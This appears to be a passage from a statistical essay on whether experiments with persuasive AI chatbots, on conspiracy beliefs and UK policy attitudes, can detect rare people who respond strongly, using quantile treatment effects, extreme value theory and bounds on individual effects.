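Even a good control arm would not turn the exceedance curve into a count of strong responders. The published results are enough to show why. In the arm where the chatbot argued for the theory, the confidence interval around 13.6 implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 17 points, after adjustment for starting ratings. Suppose the conversation raised everybody's belief by exactly 13.6 points and all the remaining spread was error. A treated person would then need an upward error of only 26.4 points to show a rise of 40. With bell-shaped errors, the share of people who would show one is

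1 − Φ((40 − 13.6) / 17.3) ≈ 6%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The experiment found 7%. Almost the whole observed tail could therefore arise without anybody having an individual effect above 13.6 points.

In a control arm with the same errors, about 1% of people would cross the 40-point line, because each would need an upward error of the full 40 points. Subtracting the control rate from the treated rate leaves about 5% of people whom the conversation pushed over the line. They had an ordinary effect on top of a fairly large upward error, so none of them is a strong responder.

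The results from this arm would also fit the opposite extreme equally well, if the ratings contained no error and 7% of people really did move by at least 40 points. With only two ratings per person and no control arm, we cannot distinguish between these two cases or any mixture of them.

In the arm where the chatbot argued against the theory, belief changes had a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the arguments had the same effect on everyone and rating errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, 12% of people would fall by 40 points or more. The observed share was 16%. If rating errors were about as large in both arms, they cannot explain all of the wider spread in this one, so people probably did differ in how far the arguments moved them. But a few people with very large effects could produce the same standard deviation as many people with moderately different ones.

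### The share of large movers who are strong responders

If error alone makes 1% of treated people jump by 40 points, as in the calculation above, and the conversation really changes the beliefs of 1 person in 10,000 by that much, only about 1% of those who jump are true responders.

This share depends heavily on how accurate the ratings are. Both ratings contain error, so the error in the change has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single rating's error. The next table assumes independent, bell-shaped errors and no ordinary persuasion effect.

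| Standard deviation of the error in one rating | People who appear to rise by 40 points through error | True responders among all who appear to rise by 40, if their rate is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1 in 130 million | nearly all |
| 8 points | 1 in 4,900 | 33% |
| 10 points | 1 in 430 | 4% |
| 12 points | 1 in 110 | 1% |
| 15 points | 1 in 34 | 0.3% |

Reducing the typical error from 12 points to 8 would raise the share of true responders from 1% to a third. Averaging several questions about the same belief, or asking each question twice, might achieve this. The top rows are probably too optimistic, though, because real errors include misread sentences and random clicks. These produce far more large jumps than a bell curve predicts, and they may occur among people whose other answers are very accurate. Questioning the large movers again on another day, which the Talk2AI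 study makes possible, would expose many of these mistakes.

Ordinary persuasion effects lower the share of true responders among people with large belief changes even further. In the first 2026 experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points toward the theory. If 1 in 10,000 people were true responders, they would make up only about one in 700 of those large movers.

### How far into the tail the curve reaches

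Even if the ratings were perfect, sample size would still be a problem. In an arm of about 546 people, each person adds 0.18 percentage points to the exceedance curve, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is about an eighteenth of that. If nobody in the arm moved beyond some point on the scale, we could exclude only rates above about 0.55%, or 1 in 182, by the rule of three.

An arm of this size has about a 5% chance of including at least one person from a one-in-ten-thousand group. The curve shows the group's rate as zero if the arm includes none of them, and as 0.18% or more, at least eighteen times too high, if it includes any.

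Pooling all four experiments helps somewhat. The chance that the 3,996 participants included at least one such person is 33%, and finding none would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,300. But pooling treats arguments for and against a theory as the same treatment, and it combines a model without safeguards, a model instructed to be accurate, and GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories. The researchers also fitted a causal forest to pooled data from the four experiments, but it estimates only group averages. A person who would respond strongly only to Grok 4 arguing for a conspiracy theory had about a one-in-eight chance of receiving that treatment in the fourth experiment, and no chance in the other three.

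## The UK political persuasion experiments: quantile treatment effects and extreme quantiles

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments on British politics that had control groups. One treated arm had 26,104 people, compared with about 546 in each arm of the first conspiracy experiment, which had no control arm. An arm of 26,104 has a 93% chance of including at least one person from a one-in-ten-thousand group. If researchers could recognise every strong responder and found none in that arm, they could rule out rates above about 1 in 8,700. In a sample this large, recognising strong responders is harder than recruiting them.

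### Three experiments with 42,357 people

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment.

Each participant received one policy stance from a list of 707, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Treated participants then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for the stance. Most control participants talked with an AI about a non-political subject, such as cats, dogs or working from home. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

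A score based on three questions is probably more accurate than the single slider in the conspiracy experiments. If the errors in the three answers were independent, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, their average would have a standard deviation of about 7. The researchers also reversed the "bad idea" answer before scoring, so someone who carelessly drags all three sliders to 100 scores only 67. But a person who misunderstands the policy may get all three answers wrong, and averaging does not correct that.

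In the third experiment, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 raised agreement by 11.8 points more than the control conversation did. GPT-4.5 raised it by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1. Among people in the 26,104-person arm who answered again a month later, the effect had faded from 9.0 points to 3.8.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what an AI designed for maximum persuasion could achieve. They used machine learning to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions and training should have been most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall, and it was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the stance. These figures are all averages, and the 500 participants were selected for their settings, so they need not include the people who moved furthest.

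### What the researchers report about differences between people

None of the 170 tables in the supplement has a title that mentions quantiles or the spread of individual changes. Two other results are indirectly relevant to the question.

In about half of the persuasive conversations, the AI could personalise its messages using information about the participant, such as their starting attitude and their reasons for it. Personalisation raised the average effect by only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation works only if different people respond to different messages, and conclude that their results favour theories in which people's responses differ little.

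That may be right about which message suits whom, but we can infer very little from it about rare strong responders. Personalisation adds nothing to the response of someone who responds strongly to every message. Even an average this precise could not reveal a large benefit to one person in 10,000.

The other result comes from an attempt to train more persuasive models. The researchers predicted each person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and personal traits. They then selected the quarter of conversations in which final attitudes most exceeded the prediction, and trained two open models to imitate those conversations. The trained models were 0.26 points more persuasive than before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

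One would expect this result if the largest unexplained changes came mostly from measurement error, or from something about the participants that a model cannot copy. It is weak evidence, though, because the training method may have failed for technical reasons. The same open models did become 2.3 points more persuasive with a different method, in which a second model predicted how persuasive each possible reply would be and chose the best. The attitude changes therefore contained some information about what persuades people, even if the largest ones were poor examples to imitate.

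### Quantile treatment effects

An average can hide a change that is concentrated among people with high or low scores. Quantiles can reveal one. The τ-quantile of a set of outcomes is the smallest value that at least a share τ of people do not exceed, so the 0.9-quantile is the 90th percentile. Let q₁(τ) be this value if everyone received the treatment and q₀(τ) the value if nobody did. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, define the quantile treatment effect as

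δ(τ) = q₁(τ) − q₀(τ).

Suppose the median agreement score is 50 in the control arm and 58 in the treated arm, and the 90th percentile is 82 in the control arm and 94 in the treated arm. The quantile treatment effect is 8 points at the median and 12 points at the 90th percentile. In a randomised experiment, researchers can estimate both by comparing the two arms.

The 12 points need not be the effect on the people at the 90th percentile, or an effect that one person in ten exceeds. An example with four imaginary people shows why.

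| Person | Score without the conversation | Score with it | Individual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gita | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Hugo | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Iris | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Jonas | 80 | 80 | 0 |

From lowest to highest, the scores are 20, 40, 60 and 80 without the conversation, and 40, 60, 80 and 80 with it. The quantile treatment effects, in the same order, are therefore 20, 20, 20 and 0. Gita moved by 60 points, but no quantile treatment effect exceeds 20. This is because she moved from the bottom of the group into a tie with Jonas at the top, and everyone she passed dropped in rank.

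The quantile treatment effects would equal the individual effects if everyone kept their place in the ordering, a condition called rank preservation. Three people would then have moved by 20 points and one would not have moved. Researchers could sort these effects to find any quantile, or count how many exceeded 50 points. They can't do this without rank preservation, but the two distributions still limit how many strong responders there could be. The benzene study shows how to calculate these limits.

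Rank preservation is especially implausible for rare strong responders. If a woman goes from 20 to 80 while most others rise by about 9 points, she overtakes much of the sample. She could keep her rank only if everyone who started above her also ended above 80, but then strong responses would not be rare.

Researchers can make Gita easier to find by using the change between the two ratings as the outcome. In the example, all four changes are 0 without the conversation, and with it they are 0, 0, 0 and 60. The quantile treatment effect at the top is now 60, which is Gita's individual effect. This works only because nobody's rating changes without the conversation. With real ratings, the largest changes in the treated arm reflect both errors and effects, as they did in the conspiracy experiments.

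### How far into the tail a large sample reaches

For quantiles near the middle, the standard error has a simple formula. With n people, the standard error of the q-quantile is approximately

√(q(1 − q) / n) / f,

where f is the density of outcomes at that quantile, meaning the share of people per point of the scale. The numerator describes how much the share of people below a given value varies by chance. Dividing by the density converts that share into points. Where few people have outcomes near the quantile, a small error in the share becomes a large error in points.

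The next table applies the formula to the largest arm in the UK experiments, in which 26,104 people talked with GPT-4o. Its control group had about 2,900 people. The calculation assumes that changes in both arms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is roughly what the published standard errors imply.

| Percentile of the change | Treated people expected beyond it | Control people expected beyond it | Standard error of the quantile treatment effect, by the formula |
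| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90th | 2,610 | 290 | 0.5 points |
| 99th | 261 | 29 | 1.1 points |
| 99.9th | 26 | 3 | 2.7 points |
| 99.99th | 2.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 points |

The quantile treatment effect at the 99th percentile can be estimated and would be useful to know. The bottom rows are less reliable than they look, because the control group probably includes nobody beyond its true 99.99th percentile, so its highest observed change is a poor estimate of that value. A small control group is sensible for comparing the average effects of many models, but a quantile treatment effect requires a good estimate of that quantile in each arm.

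A larger control group would not be enough. A control group of 20,000 would have only about two people beyond the 99.99th percentile, with a 14% chance of having none and a 14% chance of having four or more, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on a few individuals. Deuber and colleagues describe a 2018 result by Zhang on when such estimates work. If the expected number of people beyond the quantile keeps growing with the sample, the distribution of errors in the estimate approaches a bell curve and the usual confidence intervals work. If that number stays fixed at two or three, it does not, however large the sample. For this case, Zhang proposed confidence intervals based on repeatedly drawing smaller subsamples. If the expected number falls towards zero, estimates based directly on the observed quantiles no longer work.

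The formula also requires the density at a point where there are hardly any data. The table uses the density of a bell curve, which puts the 99.99th percentile at a rise of about 65 points in a treated arm with an average rise of 9. Suppose instead that one participant in 1,000 makes a mistake that produces a random rise between 0 and 100 points. The 99.99th percentile is then about 90, and the standard error in an arm of 20,000 is 7 points instead of 2.7. If the same mistakes occur in the control arm, its 99.99th percentile is also about 90, so the quantile treatment effect at that percentile is close to zero, even if one treated person in 10,000 really moved by 60 points.

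Dropout matters here too, since about 450 people in the GPT-4o arm left before giving a final rating. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that these people had kept their starting attitudes, the main findings about averages hardly changed. In a search for strong responders, however, the same assumption would rule out any among those who left. In the second experiment, 4.9% of people assigned to GPT-4.5 gave no final rating, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

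### How the end of the scale hides strong responses

As in the conspiracy experiments, people who start too high on the scale have no room for a large rise. Anyone who starts above 50 cannot rise by 50 points. If starting attitudes are spread evenly over the scale, only 10,000 people in an arm of 20,000 could show a rise that large, and a susceptibility that affects 1 person in 10,000 would be visible in only 1 in 20,000.

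To avoid this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten stances with moderate public support for their first set of conversations. The other 697 stances did not have to meet that condition. Moderate average support also does not guarantee that everyone has much room to move. A stance has an average of 50 if everyone is undecided, but also if half of the public is at 5 and the other half at 95.

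The average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 points among everyone. Part of this difference is probably because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale. Some of it may also be because people who disagreed had heard fewer of the arguments before.

The limit especially affects extreme quantiles of the final score. If 5% of control participants score 100, every percentile above the 95th is 100 in the control arm, and no treatment can raise it. The quantile treatment effect at the 99.99th percentile is then zero or negative, however individuals responded. Using changes instead of final scores removes this problem, but the largest possible change still depends on each person's starting score.

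Researchers could recruit only people who strongly disagree with a stance, which gives everyone room to rise. The results would then apply only to people like them. Another option is an outcome without a fixed maximum, such as how much of their own money people donate. (The £1 bonus in the comparison between AI and professional canvassers does not qualify, because nobody could give more than £1.)

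### Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

When an outcome is unbounded, researchers can try to estimate quantiles beyond the range of their data using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values. They measure how quickly the observed tail thins out and assume that it continues to thin out in the same way.

The simplest version applies to heavy tails, in which the share of people above a large value x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −1/g. A higher g, called the tail index, means a heavier tail. If g is 0.5, doubling a large donation threshold cuts the share of people above it to a quarter. If g is 0.3, doubling it cuts the share to about a tenth.

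The usual way to estimate g is the Hill estimator. Researchers choose a high threshold X, divide each of the k outcomes above it by X, take the natural logarithms of these ratios and average them. Suppose the threshold is £20 and four people gave more: £22, £25, £30 and £50. The ratios are 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.5, their logarithms are 0.10, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.92, and the average is 0.41. (A real analysis would use many more than four people.)

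To find the amount that only a share p of people exceed, start from the threshold, which a share k/n exceed. The share has to shrink by a factor of k/(np), and under the power law this multiplies the amount by that factor raised to the power g:

Q(1 − p) = X × (k / (np))^g.

Suppose 2,000 people have a persuasive conversation, 50 of them give more than £20, and researchers want to estimate the donation that only 1 person in 10,000 would exceed. Then np is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2, and k/(np) is 50/0.2 = 250. The estimate is £20 × 250^g, which is about £105 if the tail index g is 0.3 and about £316 if g is 0.5.

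One dataset could easily be compatible with both answers. The standard error of the Hill estimator is about g/√k, which is 0.06 if g is 0.4 and k is 50. An estimate of 0.4 therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.51. The donation that 1 person in 10,000 exceeds would be about £182, with an interval from roughly £99 to £336. These intervals do not account for error in the threshold or the possibility that the tail does not follow a power law.

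A quantile treatment effect requires the same calculation in the control arm. If the two arms had identical distributions, the two estimates would typically differ by about £80 by chance. A persuasive conversation would have to raise this extreme donation by roughly £160 for the difference to be statistically significant.

A lower threshold gives a larger k and a more precise g. But it also brings in people whose donations are not extreme, and these may follow a different pattern from the larger donations. Deuber and colleagues discuss this trade-off and mention, among other approaches, plotting the estimates for many thresholds and choosing from the first range where they are stable.

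### What the newer methods add and assume

Although extrapolation is uncertain, it can be clearly better than using the largest observations directly. Deuber and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each from a heavy-tailed distribution. For quantiles so extreme that a sample would contain less than one observation beyond them on average, the direct estimates were badly biased, while the extrapolated estimates were nearly right on average.

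Their main contribution is to extend the method to treatments that were not assigned at random. They weight each observation based on how likely somebody with those traits was to receive the treatment, and they provide confidence intervals for the effect. Their example is the effect of a college education on very high wages. The weighting works only if researchers have measured every trait that influences both treatment and outcome. Randomised persuasion experiments don't need this assumption, but they would still need heavy tails in both arms that approach a power law regularly enough.

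A bounded scale does not meet that condition. Suppose 50 of 2,000 people rise by at least 40 points and the Hill estimator gives 0.3. The formula then predicts that 1 person in 10,000 will rise by 210 points or more, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. The Hill estimator also depends on where zero is. Adding £20 to the threshold and to all four donations in the earlier example reduces g from 0.41 to 0.24. Zero pounds has an obvious meaning, but researchers could number an agreement scale from 0 to 100 or from 100 to 200, and their choice would change the extrapolation.

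*Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) removes the restriction to heavy tails by modelling outcomes above a threshold with a generalised Pareto distribution, whose index can be positive, zero or negative. A negative index means the tail has an upper limit. For example, if 2.5% of people score above 80, the index is −0.5 and the distribution's scale parameter is 10, then the limit is 100 and 1 person in 10,000 scores above 98.7. The method also combines information from many quantiles in a single calculation, instead of estimating the index first and then extrapolating. The paper applies it to extreme rainfall in the Austrian Alps.

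This method is a better starting point for ratings, but it still fits them poorly because it assumes a continuous outcome with a smooth upper tail, whereas people often answer in round numbers and many choose exactly 100. It also still compares two distributions, so it can't distinguish a person like Gita, who moves from 20 to 80, from people who would have answered 80 anyway.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate extreme quantile treatment effects separately for people with given traits. In American survey data, they find that college raises extremely high wages more for people in the Northeast and for people with higher cognitive test scores, while family income makes little difference to the effect. A persuasion researcher could ask whether a conversation raises the largest donations more among younger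 people than among older people.

The method assumes that outcomes have heavy tails and that extreme quantiles are a linear function of the measured traits. Under a further mild condition, every group then has the same tail index, so researchers can pool the largest outcomes from all groups to get more stable estimates. But these assumptions could fail in the case of interest here, if a small susceptible group has a much heavier tail than everyone else.

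The same difficulty affects extrapolation in general. The 50 largest donations in a sample of 2,000 come mostly from people who are fairly generous or were moderately persuaded. Rare strong responders may be a separate group whose reactions have a different cause. If their rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Without any of them in the sample, no method could extrapolate from the observed tail to the responses of such a group.

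### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used extreme value theory to predict, from a limited number of test queries, whether an AI model would behave dangerously when answering vastly more. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate to far more queries than they had tested. Persuasion researchers also want to extrapolate from a small test to a huge population, and they too would need test cases that resemble those in real use. But a model can answer the same query thousands of times from the same starting point, so researchers can measure even a small probability for a single query. They can't do this with a person, who remembers the first conversation. Repeated sessions, such as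 those in the Talk2AI study, provide more measurements of each participant, but the earlier sessions may have changed how that participant responds.

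## The benzene study: bounding how many people were strongly affected

In 1996, Tunca and Egeli compared chromosome damage in shoe workers exposed to benzene with damage in people who lived nearby. They could not observe the same person's cells with and without exposure. Without assuming that benzene affects everyone equally, statisticians later used their data to show, at 90% confidence, that it would damage the cells of at least 15 people in a group of 40. Persuasion researchers could count affected people in the same way, but some uncertainty about individual effects would remain however many people they recruited.

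### What unlimited data would leave unknown

As the example of the six imaginary people showed, the number of strong responders depends on how each person's outcome with the treatment pairs with their outcome without it. We can't observe this pairing, however large the sample.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a company that tests a new version of its website and finds that half the users shown each version click. The company would get the same data if the change affected nobody or if it affected everybody, winning over all the users who would not have clicked and putting off all those who would have.

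Kallus proves that even unlimited data determine the fraction of people harmed only if, among people with the same measured traits, everyone has the same outcome in at least one arm. In a persuasion experiment, this would mean that those traits perfectly predict what each person would have answered without the conversation. Rank preservation, the assumption that the conversation leaves people's outcomes in the same order, would also determine how outcomes in the two arms pair up, but it is implausible here.

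### How many people could have moved by 50 points

The two distributions do rule out some pairings. For any point y on the scale, the share of people with an individual effect above c is at least

P(Y(1) > y + c) − P(Y(0) > y)

and at most

P(Y(1) > y + c) + P(Y(0) < y).

Researchers calculate both expressions for every y, then keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. Statisticians call the results Makarov bounds. They are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. For each end of the range, some pairing of the same outcomes reaches it or comes arbitrarily close.

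Suppose 5% of treated people end above 80 and 1% of controls end above 30. Out of 100 people, five would then score above 80 with the conversation, and one would score above 30 without it. Even if that one is among the five, the other four would score 30 or below without the conversation and above 80 with it. The conversation therefore raises the scores of at least 4% of people by more than 50 points.

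For the upper bound, suppose 40% of treated people end above 50. Anyone who rises by more than 50 points must end above 50, so at most 40% rose that much. All 40% could have done so if enough people would have scored close to 0 without the conversation. But if only 30% of controls score below 50, the upper bound falls to 30%, because people who would have scored 50 or higher without the conversation have no room to rise by more than 50 points.

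The 4% example needs an unusual control group, where 99% of people score 30 or lower. On most policy questions, many people already agree, so the lower bound for a 50-point effect will often be zero. Bounds for smaller effects can still be informative. The earlier finding that debunking conversations moved at least 25% of participants below the midpoint of the scale was a bound of this kind.

Ordinary measurement error does not inflate the lower bound, which avoids the main problem with the exceedance curves in the conspiracy experiments. If a conversation raises everyone's belief by 13 points and both arms contain the same errors, the treated distribution is the control distribution moved up by 13 points. The lower bound for any larger effect is then zero, however many people appear to jump by 40. But the bound also leaves out real strong responders unless there are enough of them to change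 the shape of the treated distribution.

### What a baseline measure adds

Researchers can narrow the range by calculating bounds separately for groups of similar people and averaging the results. Kallus shows that this gives the sharp bounds when researchers know the group traits as well as the outcomes.

Suppose half the people in each arm accept a true claim, and call a person harmed if they would accept it without a conversation but reject it after one. The fraction harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%. Now suppose an earlier survey divides people into two equal groups.

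| Group | Accept the claim without the conversation | Accept it with the conversation | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted it in the survey | 90% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Rejected it in the survey | 10% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The minimum share harmed in each group is the fall in acceptance, or zero if acceptance doesn't fall. The maximum is the share who accept without the conversation or the share who reject with it, whichever is smaller. The average effect is still zero, but the range has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 10, and researchers can now be sure that the conversation harms somebody.

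On a 0 to 100 scale, they can subtract each person's earlier answer from the final one. As Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, point out, this leaves the individual effect unchanged, because the same number comes off both potential outcomes. What it reduces is the spread of outcomes within each arm. If both arms follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and the average effect is 10 points, the largest possible share of people with an effect above 50 is

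2 × [1 − Φ((50 − 10) / (2σ))].

| Standard deviation within each arm | Largest share who could have an effect above 50 points |
| --- | --- |
| 25 points | 42% |
| 15 points | 18% |
| 10 points | 4.6% |
| 5 points | 1 in 16,000 |

The smallest possible share is zero in every row, since an effect of exactly 10 points on everybody would produce the same data.

A standard deviation of 25 is plausible for final answers on their own, and 15 is roughly the figure for changes in the UK political persuasion experiments. An experiment with changes that noisy could not exclude the possibility that 18% of people are strong responders, even if it included the entire population. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 would require a standard deviation of about 5 points. It would also require tails as thin as a bell curve's, which a few misread questions would spoil. (The voter dialogue experiments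 give some idea of how well a baseline survey predicts later answers.)

### The test on the benzene data

The calculations so far assume that researchers know both distributions exactly. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for real samples, including very small ones, and applies it to the benzene data.

Tunca and Egeli studied 58 exposed workers and 20 unexposed people. Caughey and colleagues matched the 20 unexposed people with 20 exposed workers of similar age and similar drinking and smoking habits. The outcome was the percentage of each person's cells with chromosome gaps. The method requires random assignment, so Caughey and colleagues assumed that exposure was as good as random within the matched group of 40. This assumption is questionable, because people who work in shoe factories may differ from their neighbours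 in other ways. A randomised persuasion experiment would not need it.

The test starts with the hypothesis that benzene raises everyone's percentage by the same amount, say 10 points. If so, subtracting 10 from each exposed worker's result gives the result that worker would have had without benzene. The 40 adjusted results then don't depend on who was exposed.

Next, the researchers measure how much higher the exposed group's adjusted results still are. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 people out of 40, and random assignment would make them all equally likely. If at most 10% of these choices would produce a gap as large as the real one, the researchers reject the guess. (In practice, a computer can try a large random sample of the choices.)

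Fisher described this kind of test in 1935. Caughey and colleagues prove that rejecting the hypothesis that every effect is exactly 10 points also rules out every case in which all the effects are 10 points or less, whether or not they are equal. If a worker's true effect is only 4 points, subtracting 10 removes too much, which pushes the exposed group's adjusted results down and makes a large gap less likely. When a large gap appears anyway, at least one person's effect probably exceeds 10. This answers the long-standing objection that the test only refutes something nobody believed, since benzene surely doesn't affect everyone equally.

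The researchers then repeated the test with larger guesses. They rejected every guess below 14.23 points, so they were 90% confident that the largest individual effect was at least that big.

To test whether at least nine people have effects above 5 points, the researchers suppose that at most eight do. Those eight effects could be of any size, so the researchers consider the case that is hardest to reject, in which the eight are the exposed workers with the most damage and benzene caused all of it. They subtract 5 from the results of the other exposed workers, put these eight at the bottom of the ranking of adjusted results, and check whether the exposed group still ranks too high to be a coincidence.

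With eight workers set aside, the test rejected the hypothesis that all the remaining effects were below 5.04 percentage points. The ninth largest effect was therefore at least 5.04, so benzene would raise the share of damaged cells by at least 5 percentage points in at least nine of the 40 people (22.5%). With fourteen workers set aside, the test still rejected the hypothesis that benzene harmed nobody else, so at least 15 of the 40 (37.5%) would suffer some damage if exposed. These bounds all hold simultaneously at 90% confidence, so the researchers did not have to correct for multiple comparisons.

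### Rank statistics for uncommon but dramatic responses

The result depends on how the researchers measure the gap between the groups. Caughey and colleagues compared three measures on three kinds of chromosome damage. The table gives the 90% lower limit for the largest individual effect, in percentage points of damaged cells.

| Type of damage | Difference in means | Wilcoxon rank sum | Stephenson rank sum |
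| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps | 11.3 | 11.1 | 14.2 |
| Breaks | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Rearrangements | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

The Wilcoxon statistic ranks all 40 results from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the exposed workers. The statistic works well if the treatment moves everybody by a similar amount, but a few extreme results hardly affect the total, because the top result counts only twice as much as the one in the middle.

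Stephenson's version gives much more weight to the top. Imagine drawing every possible set of s people from the sample and counting the sets in which an exposed worker has the highest result. A person with rank r has the highest result in

(r − 1 choose s − 1)

of these sets, meaning the number of ways to pick the other s − 1 people from the r − 1 who rank lower. With 40 people and s = 10, the person at the top has the highest result in about 212 million sets, the person ranked 30th in 10 million, and the person ranked 20th in only 92,000. With s = 2 the statistic is almost the same as Wilcoxon's.

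In 2007, Rosenbaum proposed using these ranks to detect what Caughey and colleagues call "uncommon-but-dramatic responses to treatment". In a larger set, the highest result is more likely to belong to someone with an unusually large effect. In simulations with 120 people, Caughey and colleagues found that the Stephenson test could detect that some people benefited even when the average effect was negative, while the other two measures almost never could.

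When s is very large, the result depends on a handful of people. When the researchers added one person who would have an extremely high outcome with or without the treatment, tests with a very large s lost much of their power. They suggest s = 10. Conover and Salsburg found in 1988 that, for a closely related group of tests, sets of five or six work best when only a small fraction of people respond.

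"Uncommon" strong responders here are still more common than 1 in 10,000, a rate that would take a very large experiment to detect. Suppose the strong responders score higher than everyone else in the experiment and the two arms are the same size. If the conversation had no effect, each of the top-scoring people would be equally likely to be in either arm. The top four would all be in the treated arm about 6% of the time, and the top five about 3%. Even in these ideal conditions, then, the researchers need about five strong responders in the treated arm for a result at the 5% significance level. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would have to treat about 67,000 people for an 80% chance of including at least five, and recruit the same number of controls.

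If five treated results ranked above all the controls, researchers would have shown only that the conversation raised somebody's score. To show that it raised a score by more than 50 points, they would have to subtract 50 from the treated results and find that the five still ranked above all the controls.

### Improvements to the test

*Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) points out that the original method is too cautious. It allows for the possibility that every strongly affected person ended up in the treated arm, which random assignment makes very unlikely.

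They illustrate this with an education experiment in which 164 of 233 participants received the treatment. The original method finds that at least 88 people benefited, or 37.8% of all participants. But it reaches this number using only the treated people, and 88 is 53.7% of that group. Because the two arms should be similar, we can reasonably expect that about half of all participants would benefit from the treatment. The same argument applies to the benzene data, where the 15 people are 75% of the 20 exposed workers.

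Chen and Li make this argument rigorous in two ways. In the first, they calculate limits for the treated people, swap the roles of the arms to get limits for the controls, and combine the two sets. If each set holds with 95% confidence, the combined limits hold with at least 90% confidence. In the second, they treat the treated arm as a random sample of all participants and calculate how unevenly chance could have divided the strongly affected people between the arms. They then add the probability of a more uneven division to the test's p-value.

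Du and Li replaced the rank sums with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every point on the scale, researchers calculate the share of each arm at or below that point. The statistic is the largest amount by which the control share exceeds the treated share. Du and Li prove that, as the sample grows, the limits from this test become at least as good as the sharp bounds. In their simulations, the limits based on Wilcoxon and Stephenson ranks fell visibly short of the sharp bounds even with 100,000 people.

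They also analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 2,200 people to vocabulary or mathematics training. Using half of the participants, they found with 90% confidence that the largest effect of vocabulary training on the vocabulary score was at least 3 points, and that at least a tenth of people gained at least 2 points. Both figures were the same when they used all 2,200. In the half sample, adjusting for an earlier vocabulary test raised the lower limit for the median effect from −3 to −1 but reduced the lower limit for the largest effect from 3 to 2. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that adjusting for a baseline that improves the limit for the median effect may not improve the limits for the largest effects.

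Kallus's case study is about career counselling for unemployed people in France. Researchers need only each participant's experimental arm and answers to apply these methods to a persuasion experiment. The corrected archive from the debunking experiments should make this possible.

Sampling error can greatly reduce a lower bound. With 2,000 people in each arm, Du and Li's method at 95% confidence subtracts about 3.9 percentage points from the estimated minimum share of treated people with a large effect. In the example where 5% of treated people scored above 80 and 1% of controls scored above 30, the lower bound would fall from 4% to about 0.1%. The reduction is this large because the method covers all possible cut-offs at once. If the researchers had chosen 80 and 30 before seeing the data, an ordinary comparison of two percentages would give a lower limit of about 3.1%.

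### Why it is harder to show that almost nobody responded

These tests show that at least a certain number of people had an effect above a given size. By reversing the signs of the outcomes, researchers can also show that at least a certain number had an effect below 50 points, which puts an upper limit on the number of strong responders. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, they must show this for 9,999 of every 10,000 people. When the arms are the same size, the original method of Caughey and colleagues cannot show it for more than half of the participants. Newer methods remove that restriction, but the limit they give still cannot be lower than the sharp upper bound, which was 18% for changes as noisy as those in the UK experiments.

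Sampling error raises the limit further. One way to allow for it is to draw a band around the observed distribution that contains the whole true distribution with 95% confidence. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the distance from the observed distribution to each edge of the band as

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n)).

With 2,000 people in an arm, the band's margin is 3.0 percentage points. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% for the same number of people, about a twentieth as large. This limit is lower because it applies to a single event that was chosen in advance and never occurred, whereas the band has to cover every point on the scale, including the middle, where the observed share varies most by chance.

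The gap widens as samples grow, because the width of the band shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the limit from the rule of three shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people, while narrowing the band to 0.01 percentage points each way takes about 184 million.

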